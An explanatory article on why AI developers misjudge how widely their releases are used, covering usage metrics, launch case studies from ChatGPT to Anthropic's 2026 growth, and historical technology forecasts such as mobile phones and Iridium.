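# Why developers underestimate how widely their own AI releases will be used

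## What counts as use of an AI release

An AI release makes an AI model, or a product that runs on one, available to people outside the company that developed it. Before the release, the developer has some expectation of how many people will use it, how much, and for what. Staff may write that expectation down as a forecast, but often it shows only in the number of computers the company reserves or in the assumptions in a risk assessment. Several well-known launches, starting with OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, drew far more use than their developers had expected.

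Those launches may show that AI developers usually underestimate use, or people may simply remember the hits better than the flops. If developers do underestimate use, that matters for safety, because a company decides how much testing and protection a release gets before it knows how widely the release will be used. Use can also be measured in different ways, and a developer can predict one measure well but miss another by a factor of ten.

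### What developers release and how they count it

The most familiar kind of release is a chatbot with its own app or website, such as ChatGPT or Google's Gemini. The simplest measure of its use is the number of people who have ever opened an account. That number hardly falls even if most people try the product once and leave, so companies usually report active users instead. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), an analysis of the company's own records, counted users as active if they had sent a message in the previous seven days. Google reports monthly users, and Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026) put the Gemini app's total at just over 1 billion in October 2026. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users at about the same time, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), a summary of an interview with one of OpenAI's product leads. The gap between the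 two products is probably larger than those figures suggest, because someone who opens an app once a month is included in the monthly count but missing from most of the weekly ones.

Developers also add AI features to products that people already use. Google's AI Mode, a part of Google Search, had more than 1 billion monthly users in mid-2026, when the separate Gemini app had 950 million, according to Free Press Journal's *Google Gemini Reaches 950 Million Monthly Active Users*. Because such a feature launches to an existing audience, its number of users can grow very fast, and that growth may depend as much on where the company puts the button as on how many people wanted the feature.

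Programmers use a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send it requests and receive its answers. The number of accounts is a poor measure of this use, because one account may belong to a hobbyist and another to a company that serves millions of people. Developers instead count requests or tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Rijo reported that traffic through Google's API rose 40% in three months to nearly 32 billion tokens a minute. At that pace, it would nearly quadruple in a year. The number of people using the Gemini app grew by a little over half in a year, so a forecast of API traffic based on the app's growth would have been much too low.

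A token count can also cover a single model, while an app's user count covers every model in the app. Gemini 4 Neon, which Google launched on November 18, 2026, reached 100 trillion API tokens in less than three weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says Gemini 4 Neon Processed 100 Trillion API Tokens* (2026). That total doesn't show how many people used the model. It doesn't show revenue either, because the tokens customers send and those the model generates have different prices.

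Agents make use even harder to count. In an agent, a model works through a multi-step task on its own, as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex do when they write and run software. A single instruction from a person can set off hundreds of requests to the model. The natural unit is the finished task, but a task may be a one-line correction or a day's work, so two developers who each report a million tasks may have very different amounts of use.

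Use is hardest to measure when a developer releases open weights, because anyone can download the model's files and run them on their own machines. The developer can then neither count all the use nor withdraw the model, and is left with the number of downloads. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the company, which runs a popular site for sharing models, picks out certain files for each model and counts every request to its servers for one of them, including requests that ask only for information about a file and transfer none of it. No data about later use comes back from the user's machine. A script that fetches the same model every night therefore adds hundreds of downloads a year, while a business that fetches it once and serves a million customers adds one. *Why do we call "download counts" a noisy variable?*, which yjernite wrote for Hugging Face's research-data group,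 also lists stored copies, virtual machines with changing addresses and the removal of spam as distortions, and advises researchers to allow for them.

Even a careful count can leave out some use. OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, a regularly updated set of statistics on ChatGPT messages, covers free accounts and individual subscriptions but excludes enterprise customers and Codex. OpenAI warns that the data therefore probably underrepresent business and technical use.

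### How users can double while requests grow tenfold

A hypothetical writing assistant has 1,000 users in its first week, and each sends 10 requests. Six months later, it has 2,000 weekly users, who now use it for email as well as essays and paste in longer documents.

| | First week | Half a year later | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2 times |
| Requests per user | 10 | 50 | 5 times |
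| Requests | 10,000 | 100,000 | 10 times |
| Tokens per request | 500 | 2,000 | 4 times |
| Tokens | 5 million | 200 million | 40 times |

If the developer had forecast 2,000 users and assumed that their habits would stay as they were in the first week, it would have been exactly right about the number of users. But it would have received 100,000 requests instead of the 20,000 it had prepared for, and 200 million tokens instead of 10 million.

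The average of 50 requests a week may not describe any actual user. For example, 1,900 of the users might still send 10 a week, while 100 programmers run agents that send 810 each. The total would be the same as if everyone sent 50, but a survey of typical users would find no change.

Real measures of use also grow at different rates. In February 2026 ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, over 50 million individual subscribers and over 9 million paying business users. DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news item relaying a Bloomberg report, reports that by December it had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, of whom over 100 million paid. Weekly users had grown by about a third and paying users by roughly 70%.

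### Staff guesses, capacity plans and safety assumptions

When people say a company failed to foresee demand, they may mean that its staff guessed too low, that it had too few computers, or that it assumed too little use in its safety assessment.

A staff guess is an opinion about what will happen, which an engineer may offer in a meeting without committing anybody to anything. Colleagues disagree, so a company rarely has a single guess. Even when they agree on a number, it is unclear whether they mean the middle outcome (the median) or the average (the mean), which a few enormous outcomes can pull upward.

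A capacity plan is the amount of use that a developer prepares computers and staff to serve. It can differ from what everyone at the company expects, because the two possible mistakes have different costs. Too few computers mean slow service and lost customers, while too many mean bills without revenue. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, shows how large the second cost can be. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) uses the company's stock market prospectus to show that it owes much of its future computing bill regardless of use, while many customers can cut back with little or no notice. Some contracts run for as long as 20 years, and some of the capacity starts only between 2028 and 2031, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). By November the company's purchase and lease obligations, mostly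 for computing, came to $900.9 billion, according to *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026). A company in that position might well expect tenfold growth but order only enough computers for fivefold growth.

A shortage of computers is therefore weak evidence that a company's forecast was low, unless the company also discloses what it planned for. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did so in May 2026, in remarks that appear in CEOInterviews' *Dario Amodei on company growth*. He said the company's plan ranged from growing "only a little" to growing tenfold. Revenue and usage instead grew at an annualized rate of 80 times in the first quarter, meaning they would grow 80-fold if that pace continued for a full year. *Anthropic grew 80-fold in a single quarter* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), whose headline omits that the rate was annualized, reports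 that the growth led to strict usage limits for customers and a deal to rent an entire data center from one of Elon Musk's companies. With compounding, 80-fold growth in a year is about threefold in a quarter, and tenfold growth is about 1.8-fold. By this calculation, Anthropic ended March with roughly 1.7 times the use at the top of its planned range, which is a serious miss but much smaller than the eightfold gap between the annual figures.

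A safety assessment is a developer's study, usually done before a release, of what harm the release could do and whether the safeguards are good enough. It depends on assumptions about who will use the release and how, even if it doesn't include a number of users. For example, the assessors may expect curious adults to try out a research preview, which is a public release that the developer presents as a trial for learning rather than a finished product. If schoolchildren then adopt it for homework, that assumption is wrong, however many computers the company bought.

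A company's forecast of use, its computing capacity and its safety preparation can each be wrong while the others are right. Staff may guess far too low, but customers won't notice if the company can rent more computers within a day. A company can buy enough computers for 100 million users after its safety team has tested the product with only 100,000 in mind. A safety team can also prepare properly for use by the whole public at a company whose servers fail on the first morning.

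### Errors in users, in use per user and in purpose

Errors in estimating the number of users get the most attention, and the estimates can be too high or too low. ChatGPT is one of the most widely used AI products in the world, but OpenAI's original plan for its growth was too high. ChatGPT came close to 1 billion weekly users in July 2026, about seven months later than planned, according to *ChatGPT штурмует отметку в 1 млрд пользователей в неделю* (Darth Sahara, 2026), a Russian news item relaying a report from The Information.

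A developer can also misjudge how much each person will use a release, even if it correctly predicts the number of users. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Pro, a $200-a-month subscription, in late 2024. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had personally chosen the price and thought the plan would make money. In January 2025 he wrote that the company was losing money on it because "people use it much more than we expected", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Sam Altman says he’s losing money on OpenAI’s $200-per-month subscriptions*.

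Use per user also changes over time. In its June 2026 analysis, OpenAI followed a sample of accounts and found that people sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at the start. A developer that multiplied first-month messages per user by the expected number of users would have predicted only two thirds of the later messages, even if it had the number of users right.

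The remaining error is about what people use the release for. Altman has said that OpenAI was not considering replacing Google's search engine when ChatGPT launched, according to the same report on ChatGPT Pro. By November 2026, the number of search-like questions to ChatGPT had reached about 20% of Google's volume, according to ClawBeat's summary. OpenAI counts a request as search-like if it would once have sent someone to a search engine, as a question about health or finance might. Uses also keep changing after launch. People in OpenAI's sample had tried twice as many kinds of task after six months as they had at the start. OpenAI also found that creating written and visual material was still the most common use in work messages on its consumer plans in the first quarter of 2026, but its share had fallen as the share of more specialized tasks rose.

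Errors in estimating the number of users and the use per user multiply. A developer that expects half the actual number of users and a fifth of the actual requests per user will expect a tenth of the actual total. If one estimate is too high and the other too low, the errors can cancel out, making the total correct even though both estimates are wrong. A developer can also predict both numbers correctly but misjudge what people will use the model for, and so test it for the wrong things.

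### Failure rate, safety threshold and staged release

A model's failure rate is the share of uses in which it does a specified unwanted thing, such as giving dangerous medical advice. Multiplying this rate by the number of uses gives the expected number of failures. If the invented writing assistant fails in one request out of 10,000, it fails about once in its first week and about ten times a week half a year later, even though the model has not changed. A developer that underestimates the number of users, or how much each one uses the model, will therefore expect too few failures. If the developer is wrong about what people will use the model for, the failure rate may also differ from the one it expected, because a model that rarely fails on essays may fail often on questions about drug doses.

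A safety threshold is a level of capability or risk at which a developer must add safeguards or withhold a release. A developer may decide, for example, that a model needs special protection if it can give a novice real help with a biological weapon. Whether a model crosses that capability threshold does not depend on how many people have access to it. A risk threshold limits the expected amount of harm, which depends partly on how often the model is used. A forecast of use that is ten times too low can therefore make a release appear to be below the risk threshold when it is above it.

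Developers can supplement their forecasts by staging a release, which means opening access in steps and making a decision before each one. A developer might start with 1,000 invited testers, then add paying customers and then the public. Each step caps the number of users and lets the developer measure use per user, purposes and failures before raising the cap. A "research preview" does not necessarily have a cap, since a company can open one to everyone on the first day. A developer can stage access to open weights only until it publishes the files, because anyone with a copy can then keep it and pass it on.

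## Forecasts and outcomes for AI launches since 2022

The simplest way to check a forecast is to divide actual use by predicted use. A ratio of 10 means a release got ten times as much use as the developer expected, and a ratio of 0.8 means it got a fifth less. Developers rarely publish a forecast before a launch, so most of the known ones come from employees' memories, executives' remarks and leaks to journalists. After some famous launches, the developer admitted that it had underestimated use but never disclosed its forecast.

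### ChatGPT in November 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, with a blog post and a single tweet from Altman, and called it a "low-key research preview". Accounts differ on how many users its staff expected. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic a year later that some employees had started a betting pool on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and that the highest guess was 100,000 (quoted in Willison, 2023). OpenAI's president announced a million users within five days, so the highest guess was too low by a factor of at least ten.

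The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT*, based on interviews with four OpenAI employees two years after the launch, describes an internal Slack poll on how many users ChatGPT would attract. Most guesses were between 10,000 and 50,000. When someone suggested a million, colleagues called that wildly optimistic. ChatGPT gained roughly a million users in its first five days, 20 to 100 times as many as most of the staff had guessed.

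Both accounts could be true if OpenAI's staff held a poll as well as a betting pool. Or people may remember a single event differently, since The Atlantic relied on one employee for the story of the pool. Either way, one high guess would not have made the group's forecast accurate. If 19 people had guessed 30,000 and one had guessed a million, the median would have been 30,000 and the mean 78,500, still less than a tenth of the outcome.

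The Verge doesn't say what period the poll covered. If the staff were guessing about the first two months, they were wrong by far more, because ChatGPT had over 30 million users by then, or 600 to 3,000 times the usual guesses. The article also calls one million users OpenAI's most ambitious target, although it reports that the number was a suggestion in a chat. Neither account mentions an official company forecast.

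Hao has also reported that OpenAI set up servers for 100,000 users. This capacity plan implies the same tenfold gap as the highest bet. The comparison is rough, because the capacity needed depends on how many people are online at once, which can't be determined from a five-day total. But the servers clearly weren't enough. According to The Verge, users in Japan crashed the site within hours, while OpenAI's researchers in California were asleep.

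OpenAI had only a little evidence about demand before it launched ChatGPT. It had shared a prototype with about 50 friends and family members, and one of the researchers recalls that about 10% of them, or five people, used it every day. Such a trial can show whether people come back to a product, but not how many strangers will try it. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told The Verge that he would not have launched it just before the winter holidays if he had known how big it would be. The launch date may be better evidence of low expectations than the remembered guesses, because OpenAI chose it before anyone knew the outcome.

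A more famous statistic, that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, is an outside estimate. Teo, in *ChatGPT just turned one*, attributes it to Similarweb, which estimates website traffic. Willison, in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, points out that Similarweb bases its estimates on information from some browser extensions. He considers The New York Times's figures much more reliable. Two people with knowledge of the numbers told the newspaper that ChatGPT had more than 30 million users and roughly 5 million visits a day after two months.

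Five million visits a day is about 150 million a month. If ChatGPT had 100 million users that month, they visited an average of 1.5 times each; if it had 30 million, they visited five times each. Both are possible, but 30 million fits better with a product that people were using for homework and office work. The estimates may also differ partly because someone who opened the page and left without creating an account could appear in a traffic estimate but not in a count of users.

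### Sora sign-ups and ChatGPT images

OpenAI had much more information when it launched its video generator, Sora, on December 9, 2024. According to OpenAI's *Sora is here* (2024), the product was open only to ChatGPT Plus and Pro subscribers outside the United Kingdom, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. Plus subscribers could make up to 50 videos a month at a low resolution. OpenAI therefore knew how many existing subscribers could sign up and had limited what each could do, but it couldn't know how many people would subscribe just to get Sora.

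The Washington Times (2024) reported on launch day that Sora's site had stopped accepting new accounts because of heavy traffic. Lokmat Times' *Sora* (2024) reproduces posts from that day in which Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company had "significantly underestimated demand for sora" and that sign-ups would go on and off. His statement is direct evidence of a low forecast, whereas the shortage alone would be weak evidence. He gave no numbers, so the ratio of actual to forecast demand is above 1 but otherwise unknown.

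OpenAI may have misjudged when subscribers would make their videos. If every subscriber used the monthly allowance of 50 videos on the first day, the servers would get 30 times the average daily load, even if the total for the month was exactly what OpenAI had planned for. Altman's posts don't show whether the company misjudged the total or only the rush at the start.

OpenAI had a similar problem in March 2025, when it added a new image generator to ChatGPT. Many people used it to make pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. Altman wrote that the images were "more popular than we expected", again without saying what the company had expected. Nolan (2025) reported in *Sam Altman says ChatGPT’s viral image-generation AI is ‘melting’ OpenAI’s GPUs* that Altman announced temporary limits within days because "our GPUs are melting". (GPUs are the chips that run AI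 models.) Altman said free users would soon get three images a day.

The surge also affected another product. The Decoder's *OpenAI disables Sora video generation as user surge overwhelms servers* describes how OpenAI stopped offering video generation to new Sora users, while existing subscribers could still make unlimited videos. When products share computers, underestimating demand for one can cause a shortage in another, even if the other's forecast was adequate.

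About a week after the image generator's launch, Altman said that ChatGPT had gained a million users in an hour. Morris (2025), in *Sam Altman says 1 million people signed up for ChatGPT*, compares this with the five days it took to gain the first million in 2022, which makes the new rate 120 times as fast. The faster rate doesn't show that OpenAI's forecast was worse than in 2022, because ChatGPT already had 300 million weekly users by December 2024, according to The Verge, and a million more added only about a third of 1%. Altman was also probably describing an unusually busy hour. Much of the extra load may have come from existing users, since making images takes a lot of computing power and each person could ask for many.

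### Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026

Anthropic's case is easier to measure because Amodei disclosed both the company's planned growth and its actual growth at its developer conference in San Francisco on May 6, 2026. According to InfoQ's (2026) summary of his remarks, revenue and usage grew 80-fold instead of the planned tenfold. VentureBeat (2026) reported in a chart caption that growth was eight times the company's own forecasts.

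The factor of eight compares two yearly rates, but only one quarter had passed. Because growth compounds, the growth in a single quarter is the fourth root of the growth in a year, which makes the gap at the end of March about 1.7 times:

- Highest planned growth in the quarter: 10^(1/4) ≈ 1.78
- Actual growth in the quarter: 80^(1/4) ≈ 2.99
- Actual growth divided by planned growth: 2.99 ÷ 1.78 ≈ 1.68

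If both rates had continued, the gap would have grown to 2.8 times by the end of June and 4.8 times by the end of September, and would have reached eight times only in December.

VentureBeat's other figures are consistent with the threefold growth. Anthropic's revenue run rate, its recent revenue scaled up to a full year, was about $9 billion at the end of 2025, $19 billion in March and $30 billion in April. Tripling $9 billion gives $27 billion for the end of March, which is between the March and April figures.

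The calculation assumes that Anthropic planned to grow by the same percentage every quarter. If it had instead planned to add the same amount each quarter on the way to tenfold growth, it would have prepared for 3.25 times its starting size by the end of March, enough to cover the actual growth of about threefold. Amodei blamed the growth for the company's shortage of computers, so Anthropic probably did not have that much capacity ready. If most of the new computers were due late in the year, the company in March was more than 1.7 times the size it had prepared for.

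The ratio of outcome to forecast also depends on which part of the plan one uses. According to 宝玉's annotated account of the talk, *A Conversation with Dario and Daniela Amodei*, the plan had several scenarios, the lowest of which had no growth. The outcome was three times that scenario's figure. Amodei didn't say which scenario the company considered most likely, so the ratio for its central forecast could be anywhere between 1.7 and 3.0.

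The most ambitious scenario for 2026, tenfold growth, roughly matched Anthropic's growth in each of the previous two years. By VentureBeat's figures, the company's revenue run rate rose more than elevenfold in 2024, from $87 million in January to $1 billion in December, and about ninefold in 2025. The scenario therefore left little room for growth to speed up.

The 80-fold pace did not last. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* (2026) reports revenue of $4.8 billion in the first quarter and an expected $10.9 billion in the second, a 2.3-fold increase. The company also told investors that its run rate would pass $50 billion by the end of July. By then, the run rate would have been about $116 billion at the 80-fold pace and about $34 billion at the tenfold pace, the top of the company's plan. If the company did reach $50 billion, its run rate was a little under 1.5 times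 the top of the plan, so the gap had probably narrowed since March. Growth then slowed in the third quarter, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's prospectus.

All of these checks use revenue, which is only a proxy for use. Amodei gave a single growth figure for both revenue and usage and didn't say whether he measured usage in users, requests or tokens. Revenue can rise faster than the number of users if existing customers buy more or switch to a more expensive plan. VentureBeat reports that by February, weekly users of Claude Code had doubled since January 1, while business subscriptions had quadrupled.

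Reported revenue also depends on accounting. OpenAI has argued that Anthropic's $30 billion is about $8 billion too high because it includes the share of sales that goes to partners such as Amazon and Google. Excluding that share would hardly change the growth rate, as long as it was similar at the start and end of the quarter.

Measured use can also be lower than demand. Anthropic limited how much its customers could use Claude, and Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that some users said on social media they were cancelling their subscriptions over performance problems. The company could not count the requests that customers would have sent without the limits. Some demand also went uncounted in ChatGPT's first days and while Sora's sign-ups were paused, so the ratios for launches that ran out of capacity are probably too low.

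### OpenAI's missed targets

OpenAI has also overestimated its growth. It missed its goal of 1 billion weekly ChatGPT users by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal story. It also missed several monthly sales targets in early 2026, after Anthropic gained ground among programmers and businesses. OpenAI called the Journal's story "prime clickbait" and said the company was "firing on all cylinders", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI called the growth report clickbait*.

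Neither account gives the number of weekly ChatGPT users at the end of 2025, but it was probably between 800 and 900 million, which gives a ratio of 0.8 to 0.9. Willison (2025) reports 800 million users in November 2025, although he calls them monthly users, and ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026.

The highest bet in 2022 was too low by a factor of ten, or about 900,000 users. The target for 2025 was proportionally much closer, but it was too high by 100 to 200 million users. The delay in reaching it was temporary, since Search Engine Journal's *History Of ChatGPT* records more than 1.2 billion weekly users in October 2026.

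Managers may set a target they expect to miss in order to push their staff, so a missed target doesn't always mean a bad forecast. If OpenAI's analysts privately expected 850 million users, their forecast was good even though the company missed its target. The guesses from 2022 can be treated as forecasts because they came from a betting pool, which wasn't meant to motivate anyone.

In the most recent miss, OpenAI's annualized revenue was roughly $50 billion at the end of November 2026, about 20% below what the company had expected, which implies a forecast of about $62 billion. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) attributes these figures to The Wall Street Journal, which partly blamed the poor reception of GPT-6.2, OpenAI's latest model.

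OpenAI's revenue had hardly changed in two months, but it would have had to grow by about 25% in that time to reach $62 billion. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, reports that revenue had grown by 50% between the second and third quarters, a pace that would have added about 31% in two months. If OpenAI made its forecast around the end of September, it was assuming that growth would slow only a little.

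This miss is weak evidence about use. Many ChatGPT users pay nothing, and subscribers pay the same however many messages they send, so use can rise while revenue stays flat. The number of weekly users is also inconclusive, because reports from October and December both put it at more than 1.2 billion.

The revenue figure is partly a projection. Landymore explains that OpenAI adds its subscription income to an estimate of how much customers will use its products over a year, based on recent data. OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates the figure.

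### The Sora app and an underused data center

Sora, which drew more demand than OpenAI expected in 2024, later became one of the company's best-known failures. In late September 2025, OpenAI launched a separate Sora app built around a new version of the model. Broderick and Bumas, in *OpenAI's Sora 2 started off scorching hot*, report that people downloaded it a million times in five days, faster than ChatGPT reached a million, even though it worked only on iPhones and new users needed an invitation. In December, when the app was also available on Android, people downloaded it just over 3 million times, or about 100,000 times a day, half the rate of the first five days.

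Download counts also didn't show how many people stopped using the app. Daily users peaked at around a million shortly after launch and soon fell by more than half, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*. The Decoder reports that the number never recovered and that the app cost OpenAI about $1 million a day. With half a million daily users, that is about $2 per user per day.

OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would close the Sora app. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) describes the decision as part of an effort to save computing power and focus on fewer products. OpenAI never published a forecast for the app, so we can't calculate a ratio of actual to predicted use. The company might have expected most early users to leave, but it seems unlikely that it would have built a separate app and closed it within about seven months if use had met its expectations.

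By its fifth day, the app had beaten ChatGPT's early record. A forecast made then would probably have been too high, because anyone who expected the app to follow ChatGPT's later growth would have prepared for tens of millions of users within two months.

Developers can also build too much capacity. In May 2026, Anthropic needed more computers because it had planned for too little growth. It rented Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, that belonged to Elon Musk's AI business, which develops the chatbot Grok. VentureBeat writes that Grok never attracted enough users to fill the data center's capacity of more than 220,000 GPUs. It does not report a forecast of Grok's users, and companies also use such data centers to train models, so the size of the error is unknown.

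### Forecasts and outcomes compared

Each ratio in the table is the outcome divided by the forecast, target or plan, so a ratio above 1 means the developer expected too little. The ratios aren't directly comparable, because some concern users and others revenue, and because a staff guess, a sales target and a capacity plan serve different purposes.

| Release or measure | Forecast, target or plan | Outcome | Ratio |
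|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2022: highest bet | 100,000 users in the first week | 1 million in five days | At least 10 |
| ChatGPT, 2022: most guesses in the Slack poll | 10,000 to 50,000 users, period unknown | 1 million in five days | 20 to 100 |
| ChatGPT, 2022: highest suggestion in the Slack poll | 1 million users, period unknown | 1 million in five days | About 1 |
| ChatGPT, 2022: servers | Capacity for 100,000 users | 1 million in five days | Roughly 10 |
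| Sora website, December 2024 | Not published | Sign-ups paused on launch day | Above 1, size unknown |
| ChatGPT images, March 2025 | Not published | Temporary limits on use | Above 1, size unknown |
| Anthropic, first quarter of 2026: revenue and usage | Growth of up to 1.8 times | Growth of 3.0 times | 1.7 or more |
| ChatGPT, end of 2025: weekly users | 1 billion | Probably 800 to 900 million | 0.8 to 0.9 |
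| OpenAI, November 2026: annualized revenue | About $62 billion | About $50 billion | 0.8 |
| Sora app, 2025–2026 | Not published | Daily users fell by more than half; app closed | Probably below 1, size unknown |
| Colossus 1: capacity for Grok | Not published | Spare capacity, rented to Anthropic | Below 1, size unknown |

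## Whether forecasts of new technology err low as a rule

The known AI launches missed their forecasts in both directions, and there are too few of them to show a pattern. Companies have forecast demand for other new technologies for much longer. Some of those products sold many times better than anyone had planned, while others cost billions of dollars and attracted hardly any customers. A writer could therefore pick famous examples to argue that forecasters are too cautious or too optimistic.

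### Forecasts that were too low

The best-known low forecast is about mobile phones. Sisodia, a business professor, wrote around 1994 that AT&T's research arm, Bell Labs, had predicted a decade earlier that the United States would have 900,000 mobile phone users by 2000. The country already had about 20 million when he wrote. The entrepreneur Salim Ismail, quoted on the site Quotewise, attributes a similar forecast of under a million to the consulting firm McKinsey, which he says advised AT&T to stay out of the business. He puts the actual number in 2000 at 100 million, more than 100 times either forecast. It is unclear who made the prediction, but in both accounts it was far too low.

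Other people in the industry also expected a small market. In early 1984, when fewer than 50,000 Americans had mobile service, a telephone company's marketing director predicted more than 2 million subscribers by the end of the century. The forecast seemed boastful at the time, according to RCR Wireless, but it was too low by a factor of about 50.

Forecasters kept making this mistake even after mobile phones had become popular. Kelly wrote in *A finger in the airwaves?*, a mid-1990s paper from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), that equipment suppliers, network operators and consultants had all underestimated the market for a decade. The ITU also collected forecasts from the trade press of around 1991. One consultancy had expected 1.9 million Europeans to use GSM, a digital phone standard, by 1995, but more than 7 million did by the middle of that year. A decade of low forecasts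 is better evidence of a bias than one bad guess, but they all concerned the same market, so whatever misled one forecaster probably misled the others too.

IBM made a similar mistake with the 650, one of its first computers. It originally expected to sell 50 and made nearly 2,000, according to the Computer History Museum's *IBM 650 System*. History of Information's *The IBM 650 "Magnetic Drum Data Processing Machine"* records that by mid-1955 customers had installed more than 75, and IBM expected to deliver over 700 more in the next few years. Early sales had led IBM to raise its forecast about fifteenfold, but the final total was still more than twice the new forecast.

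A more famous IBM forecast is almost certainly a myth. People often quote Thomas J. Watson, who led the company for four decades, as saying that the world needed only about five computers, but there is no record that he said it. The story probably began with his son, Thomas J. Watson Jr., who told shareholders in April 1953 about a sales trip for another early computer, the 701. IBM showed its plans to about 20 organizations, expecting five orders from the trip, and got 18.

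Forecasters for the Xerox 914, an automatic office copier, asked the wrong people. According to CNN Money, one consulting group interviewed mail room managers and executives, who saw few uses for the machine, but not secretaries, who became its main users. Xerox sold more than 200,000 copiers.

A more recent example is Pokémon GO, a smartphone game that Niantic launched in July 2016. Google Cloud, which supplied the servers, wrote that the launch teams had put worst-case player traffic at about five times their target, but traffic reached 50 times the target. *Keeping Pokémon Go going*, from Data Center Dynamics, reports that Niantic had reserved enough servers for its worst case, so its capacity plan was too low by a factor of about ten, compared with 50 for its forecast.

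Niantic had expected Australia and New Zealand to produce 4% of its worldwide target traffic. The error was obvious within six hours. After one day, the two countries were producing 2.5 times the worldwide target, which was half of Niantic's worldwide worst case and more than 60 times what it had expected from them.

### Forecasts that were too high

AT&T was far too optimistic about the Picturephone, a telephone with a screen and a camera. Invention & Technology's *Sometimes A Dumb Notion* reports that when AT&T introduced a version for homes and offices in 1970, company officials predicted 100,000 subscribers by 1975, a million by 1980 and 3 million by the mid-1980s. In July 1974, Pittsburgh, where the service had started, had five Picturephones, according to BizTech Magazine (2017), citing AT&T. The whole country had hundreds, less than 1% of the 100,000 forecast for 1975.

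The Institute for the Future, an outside research group, was just as hopeful in a 1969 study for AT&T, which predicted 3 million Picturephones by 1985. The marketing professor Steven Schnaars describes the study in *Megamistakes* (1989), in a passage that *Quote dump for Megamistakes* reproduces. If Sisodia is right about who made the mobile phone forecast, AT&T overestimated adoption of the Picturephone by a factor of more than 100 and underestimated adoption of the mobile phone by about as much.

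The satellite phone company Iridium made a more expensive mistake. It spent $5 billion on a network that let customers make calls from anywhere in the world, and in 1998 it forecast 500,000 subscribers by the following year, according to Time. That forecast was suspiciously close to the 500,000 to 600,000 customers it needed to break even. By May 1999 it had 10,294, about a tenth of what it had promised its lenders by then, according to Computerworld's *Iridium woes cast a shadow over satellite services* (1999). It had about 20,000 when it filed for bankruptcy that August (Doublet, *Global phone system on hold but not dead*, 1999).

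Iridium's satellite phones cost $3,000, and calls cost $3 to $8 a minute. According to a case summary from the NSF, the US science-funding agency, ordinary mobile networks were spreading quickly in the places where people made most of their calls, but Iridium's leaders didn't lower their targets in response. Iridium therefore overestimated demand for its phones partly because it underestimated how widely mobile networks would spread, and other companies that underestimate a technology will tend to expect too much demand for its competitors.

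The Segway, a two-wheeled electric scooter, was also a disappointment. Company officials thought they might sell 100,000 in the first year but sold about 6,000, according to The New Atlantis. That sales figure is credible because the company recalled nearly every Segway in 2003, and Time puts the recall at 6,000 machines. The company sold about 140,000 over two decades, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Segway Is Dead, but Its Technology and Vision Lives On*. That averages 7,000 a year, so the first year was fairly typical.

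### Studies of many forecasts

Researchers who studied larger sets of forecasts mostly found them too high. For *Megamistakes*, Schnaars went through dozens of studies and articles from the 1960s onward, including corporate forecasts and predictions in Business Week and The Wall Street Journal. Only about 20% of the forecasts were accurate, according to *Flawed Forecasts*, The Christian Science Monitor's review of the book. Schnaars concluded that most forecasts of growing markets, especially for technology, were "grossly optimistic".

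Schnaars also reported that forecasters seldom missed a big success but predicted many successes that never happened. In a passage that a reader quotes on Goodreads, he lists microprocessors, computers, video recorders and microwave ovens among the markets they had anticipated.

Schnaars's sample makes forecasters look more optimistic than they were, because he studied predictions of growth. These can easily turn out too high, since many new markets never grow. Magazines rarely publish forecasts that a product will stay small, so he would have found few of the forecasts most likely to be too low. For example, a magazine would have been unlikely to report the internal estimate of 50 IBM computers as a prediction of growth.

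*What lessons from Megamistakes continue to apply* points out that some of the forecasts he counted as failures were also right about the technology but wrong about the date. In 1968, when businesses were using only 4,000 fax machines to send documents, an executive predicted that sales would reach 500,000 within a few years. Sales were still below 300,000 in 1987, though growing very fast. A prediction that was much too high for the 1970s might have been too low for the 1990s.

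Computing was the exception in Schnaars's study. He wrote that even boastful predictions about computers had come true, because prices kept falling and each fall opened a larger market. In 1962, the computer pioneer John Mauchly predicted that businesspeople would carry computers in their pockets by the 1980s. *What lessons from Megamistakes continue to apply* suggests that computing did so well because it was useful to almost every industry. AI is too, so forecasts for computers may be a better guide than forecasts for scooters. But the fact that optimistic forecasts of computing were often right doesn't show that typical forecasts were too low.

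Kenneth Kahn, who studies product development, took a different approach in the early 2000s and asked companies how accurate their own forecasts had been one year after launch. The PDMA Handbook of New Product Development's *New Product Forecasting Benchmarks* gives the average accuracy he found for six types of product:

| Type of product | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Cheaper version of an existing product | 72% |
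| Improved product | 65% |
| Addition to an existing product line | 63% |
| Existing product in a new market | 54% |
| Product in a category new to the company | 47% |
| Product new to the world | 40% |
| Average of all six | 58% |

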